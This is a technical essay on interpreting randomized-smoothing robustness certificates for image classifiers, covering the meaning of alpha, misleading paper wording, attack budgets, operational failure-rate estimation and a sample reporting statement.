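
The approximation appears to fail badly in the paper's own results. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, with networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling gives a certified accuracy of 8.4 percent at radius 0 and the new method gives 85.4 percent. At radius 1 the figures are 0.0 and 75.2 percent. The paper presents the higher figures as an improvement in certified robustness, and also reports that the time per image falls from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds.

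A radius of 1 at $\sigma=0.5$ requires a vote share of at least 97.7 percent. Sampling 100,000 noisy copies of an image would almost certainly detect a share even slightly above that, and ordinary sampling found no such image with the correct class. Assuming both methods used the same network and images, the new method's bound is therefore too high for practically all of the 75.2 percent. We also can't treat its certificates as valid for the smoothed classifier that the linear approximation describes, because the approximation changes from one input to the next, while the radius theorem requires the same base classifier at the original and the perturbed input.

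Conformal calibration could in principle turn this approximation into a valid marginal method. We would compare its bounds with real votes on held-out inputs and subtract an offset, as we did with the surrogate. For this network, however, on at least two thirds of the images, the bound is 0.977 or more while the correct class has at most about half of the real votes. Even at a failure level of 0.25, the offset would have to be at least 0.47, which would limit the radius to about 0.03.

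## Stating how often failures will occur in deployment

Suppose a service runs CERTIFY on a million queries, with $\alpha=0.001$ and fresh noise for each. It uses Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with $\sigma=0.25$, which had 49 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Assume for now that the queries resemble the test images.

### What alpha limits over a million queries

Each run returns a false certificate with probability at most 0.001, so we should expect at most 1,000 false certificates. Because each run draws fresh noise, the actual number will rarely be much higher, and the chance of more than 1,100 is below one in a thousand. This holds for any queries, even if an attacker chooses each one after seeing the answers to all the earlier ones, because the service draws the noise for each query only after receiving it.

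The limit no longer holds if the attacker can learn the noise in advance. A service that resets its random seed before every query uses the same batch of noise each time, so an attacker who obtains the seed can search offline for an image on which that batch gives a false certificate. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which applies smoothing to the detection of re-uploaded images, excludes this attack from its threat model by assuming fresh randomness that the attacker can't control.

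Other kinds of failure are far more common than false certificates.

| Outcome | Queries out of a million | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | at most 1,000 expected | $\alpha$ |
| Correct class, certified at 0.5 or more | about 490,000 | Certified accuracy of 49 percent |
| Correct class, smaller certified radius | about 180,000 | 67 percent correct, minus 49 |
| Wrong class or abstention | about 330,000 | The remaining 33 percent |
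| Successful attack | unknown | Depends on the attackers |

About 510,000 queries lack a correct answer certified at radius 0.5. Lowering $\alpha$ to one in a million would reduce the expected number of false certificates from 1,000 to 1 but leave the 510,000 almost unchanged.

Few services could certify every query. Certifying a million queries at 110 seconds per image would take one graphics processor three and a half years, while running PREDICT with 100 noisy copies per image would take about 42 hours. A service is more likely to certify a test sample beforehand and use only PREDICT in operation. The $\alpha$ in its certificates then applies only to a few hundred certification runs, and PREDICT's answers to the million queries have a separate failure probability.

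### Four misreadings of alpha

| Misreading | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "The classifier is 99.9 percent robust." | "Each certification run had at most a 0.1 percent chance of returning a false certificate. On the test set, 49 percent of images were correct and certified at radius 0.5." |
| "One attack in a thousand succeeds." | "If a certificate is true, no perturbation shorter than its radius changes the smoothed classifier's prediction. We have no estimate of how often other attacks succeed." |
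| "0.1 percent of deployed predictions fail." | "On test images, the prediction procedure gave a wrong label for 30 percent and abstained on 1 percent." |
| "0.1 percent of issued certificates are false." | "Over a million runs, we expect at most 1,000 false certificates, however many certificates the runs produce." |

Calling a classifier "99.9 percent robust" presents the operator's choice of $\alpha$ as a property of the classifier. The operator could call the same classifier "99.9999 percent robust" after setting $\alpha$ to one in a million. In the earlier example with 90,000 votes, that change only lowers the radius from 0.632 to 0.628.

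Setting $\alpha$ to 0.001 does not mean that one attack in a thousand will succeed, because $\alpha$ is not a probability over attacks. If a certificate is true, no perturbation inside its radius changes the prediction of $g$. If the certificate is false, a perturbation that changes the prediction does so every time, because $g$ is deterministic. The success rate of attacks larger than the certified radius depends on their size. *Double Down on Defense* tests eight perceptual hashes, which are compact codes for recognizing copies of an image. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.001 and certified radii of about 0.3, attackers who knew the whole system succeeded in 0.09 percent of cases with perturbations of length 40, in 4.6 percent at length 90 and in 30.8 percent at length 180.

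Most wrong predictions in deployment occur because $g$ itself is wrong. With 10,000 noisy copies per query, PREDICT would mislabel about 300,000 of the million queries. It would return a class other than $g$'s at most 1,000 times on average.

The claim about issued certificates uses the wrong denominator, because $\alpha$ is a rate over all runs. If 490,000 certificates reach radius 0.5 and the limit is 1,000 false ones, up to about 0.2 percent of them could be false. This percentage is higher at radii that fewer queries reach.

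### How papers word the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues write that CERTIFY had "at most a 0.1% chance" of giving a radius within which the prediction of $g$ could change, which is correct for a single run.

*Double Down on Defense* is equally careful in its appendix, which gives the settings ($n_0=100$, $n=5{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$, with 300 image pairs per hash) and says that the confidence statement is "pointwise for each certified pair". With independent noise, the chance of at least one interval failure among the 2,400 certificates for all eight hashes could therefore be as high as 91 percent.

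The abstract of the same paper describes a radius of approximately 0.3 as "formally guaranteeing" that no perturbation within it can evade detection. It doesn't mention $\alpha$ or that 0.3 is an average over the tested pairs. For seven of the eight hashes, the average is 0.2993, which is exactly the maximum radius that 5,000 unanimous votes can certify at $\sigma=0.1$, so the figure mostly reflects the number of noise draws.

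Smoothing certificates ensure stability rather than correctness. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces smoothing as a technique "to ensure the correctness of machine learning models", but its own definition a few paragraphs later makes clear that the guarantee is stability.

Seferis and colleagues add noise to an image, give it to a chatbot with a text prompt, and have a second model judge whether each answer is harmful. A certificate shows that the judge's majority verdict stays "harmless" when someone alters the image slightly. They argue that the lower bound on the share of answers judged harmless also holds for the share that are actually harmless, provided that the judge errs less than half the time.

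Their proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on harmful and harmless answers. Suppose that 60 percent of answers are harmful, and the judge misses a third of those but never errs on harmless ones. Its error rate is only 20 percent, but it labels 60 percent of answers harmless when only 40 percent are. The procedure would certify "harmless" for a chatbot that mostly gives harmful answers.

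These examples are too few to show how common loose wording is. In both papers that have it, the loose wording appears in the opening summary, which more people read than the technical sections.

### Certifying an input that may already be altered

Test-set certificates are usually computed at clean images. In deployment, a service receives an image $x'$, which an attacker may have made from a clean image $x$ that the service never receives. If the attacker moved the image by less than the certified radius, a true certificate at $x'$ guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives $x$ the same class, but not that the class is right.

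The attacker can also reduce the radius that the service obtains. If the clean image has a vote share of $p_A$ and radius $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, then after a move of length $d$ the radius is at least

$$\sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac d\sigma\Big)=R-d .$$

For a linear classifier, an attacker who moves straight towards the boundary reduces the radius by the full size of the perturbation. To be sure of a radius of 0.5 at the received image after a perturbation of up to 0.5, we therefore need a radius of 1 at the clean image. The relevant figure is certified accuracy at radius 1, apart from a small allowance for sampling error at the received image. It is zero for the classifier with $\sigma=0.25$, which can't return a radius above 0.95, and 37 percent for the one with $\sigma=0.5$. A service that accepts only certificates of 0.5 or more might have to refuse most images under attack, even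 though 49 percent of clean images are certified at 0.5.

Detecting re-uploads is easier because the platform already has the published image. It can certify in advance that an exact copy matches. If that certificate is true and has a radius of 0.3, every re-upload within 0.3 of the published image also matches.

### A combined budget for certifying and predicting

If someone submits an altered version of a certified image, the service answers with PREDICT, which has its own failure probability. Cohen and colleagues bound the errors of CERTIFY and PREDICT separately, and the union bound combines them.

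Suppose the service certifies $x$ at level $\alpha_1$ and obtains class $c$ and radius $R$. Later it receives $x+\delta$, with $\delta$ shorter than $R$, and runs PREDICT with fresh noise at level $\alpha_2$. If the certificate is true, then $g(x+\delta)=c$. If PREDICT also makes no error, it returns $c$ or abstains. A wrong answer, meaning a class other than $c$, therefore requires at least one of the two failures:

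$$\Pr[\text{certificate issued and answer other than } c]\ \le\ \alpha_1+\alpha_2 .$$

With both levels at 0.001, the limit is 0.002. If the service certifies a million images and later answers one altered version of each, we should expect at most 2,000 such answers.

The limit holds even if the attacker chooses $\delta$ after seeing the certificate, because a true certificate covers the whole ball at once. But each later answer uses new noise and adds another $\alpha_2$ to the limit, which becomes $\alpha_1+k\alpha_2$ for $k$ submissions. To keep the total at 0.001 over a thousand submissions, the service could use $\alpha_1=0.0005$ and $\alpha_2=5\times10^{-7}$. PREDICT then needs more noisy copies to avoid abstaining too often.

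If the service answers a query with the class that CERTIFY returned for that same query, a single $\alpha$ is enough, because a certificate without an interval failure has both a valid radius and the class that $g$ predicts.

### Evidence for a failure rate

To estimate how often a service will give wrong answers, we need labelled inputs drawn at random from the population it will serve. Benchmark images may not represent that population. Cullen and colleagues warn that the limited diversity of the standard datasets makes it hard to transfer certification results to other data.

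For a certified accuracy of 49 percent on 500 random images, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 4.4 percentage points on either side. To include the certification noise, let $A$ be the true certified accuracy in the population. An image that $g$ doesn't classify correctly throughout the ball is counted as certified with probability at most $\alpha$, so a random image is counted with probability at most $A+\alpha(1-A)$. The one-sided 95 percent Clopper–Pearson bound for 245 out of 500 then gives $A\ge45.2$ percent. The noise accounts for less than 0.1 percentage points of the 3.8-point gap between this bound and 49 percent.

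*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* notes that there is little research on certified robustness across a whole input distribution, and derives a theoretical bound for it. The bound holds with a chosen probability over the draw of the training data, but its error term contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a usable percentage.

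A claim about failure rates involves two numbers that people easily confuse. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies on sampled episodes, separates the highest acceptable failure probability from the confidence that the true probability is below it. To show with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of predictions fail, we need

$$(1-0.001)^N\le0.05,$$

which means $N=2{,}995$ random labelled queries without a single failure. Drawing 100,000 noisy copies of one image adds only one query to this count.

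More tests are needed if some failures occur. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with safety-related systems, gives an approximate interval for rare failures. Its half-width is $z\sqrt{\hat p/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate, $n$ is the number of tests, and $z=1.96$ at 95 percent confidence. If one query in 2,000 fails, about 12,000 random tests reduce the half-width to 0.0004, enough to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

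### Operational profiles

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in use its operational profile. For an image classifier, this is the distribution of images that users submit. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a program has no single failure rate, because two users with different inputs can experience different rates.

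*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much the failure rate can depend on the mix of inputs. GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. If the harder test makes up 10 percent of use, the failure rate is about 13 percent, and if it makes up 90 percent, the rate is about 41 percent. Certified accuracy can change with the mix of inputs in the same way.

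Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the profile with evidence about robustness. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate the probability of misclassifying a random input as

$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i .$$

Here $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell. They estimate $\mathrm{Op}_i$ from operational data and $\lambda_i$ by comparing the classifier's output at random points in the cell with the cell's true label. The true label is needed because a classifier can give the same wrong label throughout a cell.

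However, many cells contain no labelled data, and there Dong and colleagues take the classifier's own majority prediction as the true label. If the classifier gives the same wrong class throughout such a cell, the method counts it as correct. This may explain why, in their main two-dimensional example, the method estimates an error probability of 0.49 percent while the error on test data is 1.80 percent. The estimates are also below the test error in their other two two-dimensional examples.

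The upper confidence bound in the main example is 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. Unless the column lists standard deviations, the bound should be about 0.9 percent, which is still only half the measured test error.

A smoothing certificate for the correct class could be evidence that $g$ makes no errors within a small region. But two different photographs normally differ by much more than 0.5, so certificates for test images provide almost no direct evidence about a new photograph. They support a claim about new photographs only because the test images are a random sample of the same population.

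The profile is also an estimate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) computes a range for each group's share of use from a log, instead of assuming a single prior. With a prior weight equal to two observations, a log of 100 queries with 5 night photographs gives a share between 4.9 and 6.9 percent. For cases where the failure records are incomplete too, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates the lowest confidence in a failure bound that is consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

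### Attacks and security

An operational profile describes ordinary use, and attackers can change it. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent fewer failures than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, similarly argue that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that rarely occur in operation. This is reasonable for accidental failures, but an attacker who knows about a 5,000-year fault can trigger it every day.

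A failure rate that includes attacks depends on how many queries attackers alter, how much they alter them, and how they choose them. In the million-query example, suppose attackers alter 10,000 images by less than 0.5 each. If they choose images at random, they add at most about 1,800 wrong answers to the 330,000 wrong or missing ones, because only 18 percent of images are correct but not certified at 0.5. If they target the correct but uncertified images, all 10,000 attacks might succeed. These figures exclude abstentions that attackers force and errors by PREDICT. Attackers who can alter images by more than 0.5 could also succeed against the 490,000 certified images.

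The limit of 0.5 applies only to Euclidean length. Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate for one measure of size may cover only much smaller changes under another. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by one step out of 255 would be invisible, but the change has a Euclidean length of 1.52, three times the certified radius.

They conclude that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples can't be, and recommend giving only trusted people access to them. In the example, publishing the radius for every image would show attackers which 180,000 images are weakly certified, while publishing only the certified accuracy would not.

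Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They reply that calling it a guarantee may lead operators to neglect other defences. They also consider the objection that certificates are still mainly for specialists, and answer that others in an organization may rely on them without understanding their limits. Both replies are predictions about behaviour, and the paper gives no evidence from operators who use certificates. They call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. Loose wording in published abstracts makes the concern plausible, but clearer reporting could address much of it while keeping the protection that a true certificate provides.

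### Monitoring for change

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, describe a safety assurance process in which developers could sample inputs from the conditions the system is designed for, certify each one, compare the radii with acceptance criteria set in advance, and repeat these steps whenever the model changes. This supports a claim about failure frequency only if the sample reflects how often each condition occurs. Zhao adds that a change in the users or in how people judge failures also calls for a new assessment.

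Monitoring can use certificates computed from fewer noise draws. Seferis and colleagues find that using 10 to 100 times fewer draws typically reduces the radius by about 20 percent. With 1,000 draws per image, certifying 1,000 random queries would take about 18 minutes on the hardware that needed 110 seconds for one full certificate. If the share of queries certified at radius 0.5, regardless of class, fell from 60 to 50 percent between two such samples, the drop would be about 4.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

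This check requires no labels, so it can't detect a change that makes predictions wrong but leaves them stable. The operator should also label a random sample of queries at regular intervals.

### A model reporting statement

Zhao suggests stating the users, the version of the system, the unit of use, what counts as a failure, the confidence level and the conditions for reassessment. The following report gives these details for a smoothed classifier, with invented figures that match the example.

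| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Photographs submitted to the service in September 2026, with no known attacks |
| Test sample | $m=500$, drawn at random and labelled by two reviewers |
| System | Model version 3.1, $\sigma=0.25$ |
| Certification | $n_0=100$, $n=100{,}000$, $\alpha=0.001$, fresh noise for each image |
| Result at radius 0.5, chosen beforehand | 245 correct and certified |
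| Other images | 90 correct with a smaller radius, 130 wrong, 35 abstentions |
| Corrections | None for individual certificates; the population bound allows for certification noise and the choice of images |
| Deployed procedure | PREDICT, $n=10{,}000$, $\alpha=0.001$ per submission |
| Its results on the same images | 345 correct, 150 wrong, 5 abstentions |
| Threat model | Perturbations of Euclidean length below 0.5; frequency of attacks unknown |
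| Reassessment | After any change to the model or image processing, or if the certified share of a monitoring sample falls by 5 points |

The claim itself could read:

> With 95 percent confidence, the smoothed classifier is correct on at least 45.2 percent of photographs from this population and remains correct if someone alters them by less than 0.5. When someone submits such an altered photograph, the service gives a wrong answer with probability at most 0.1 percent per submission, but it may decline to answer. Without attacks, about 30 percent of all answers are wrong, with a margin of 4 percentage points. We make no claim about larger or different alterations.

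If the operator also publishes the individual certificates and wants 99.9 percent confidence that all of them are true, each of the 500 runs must use $\alpha=2\times10^{-6}$.
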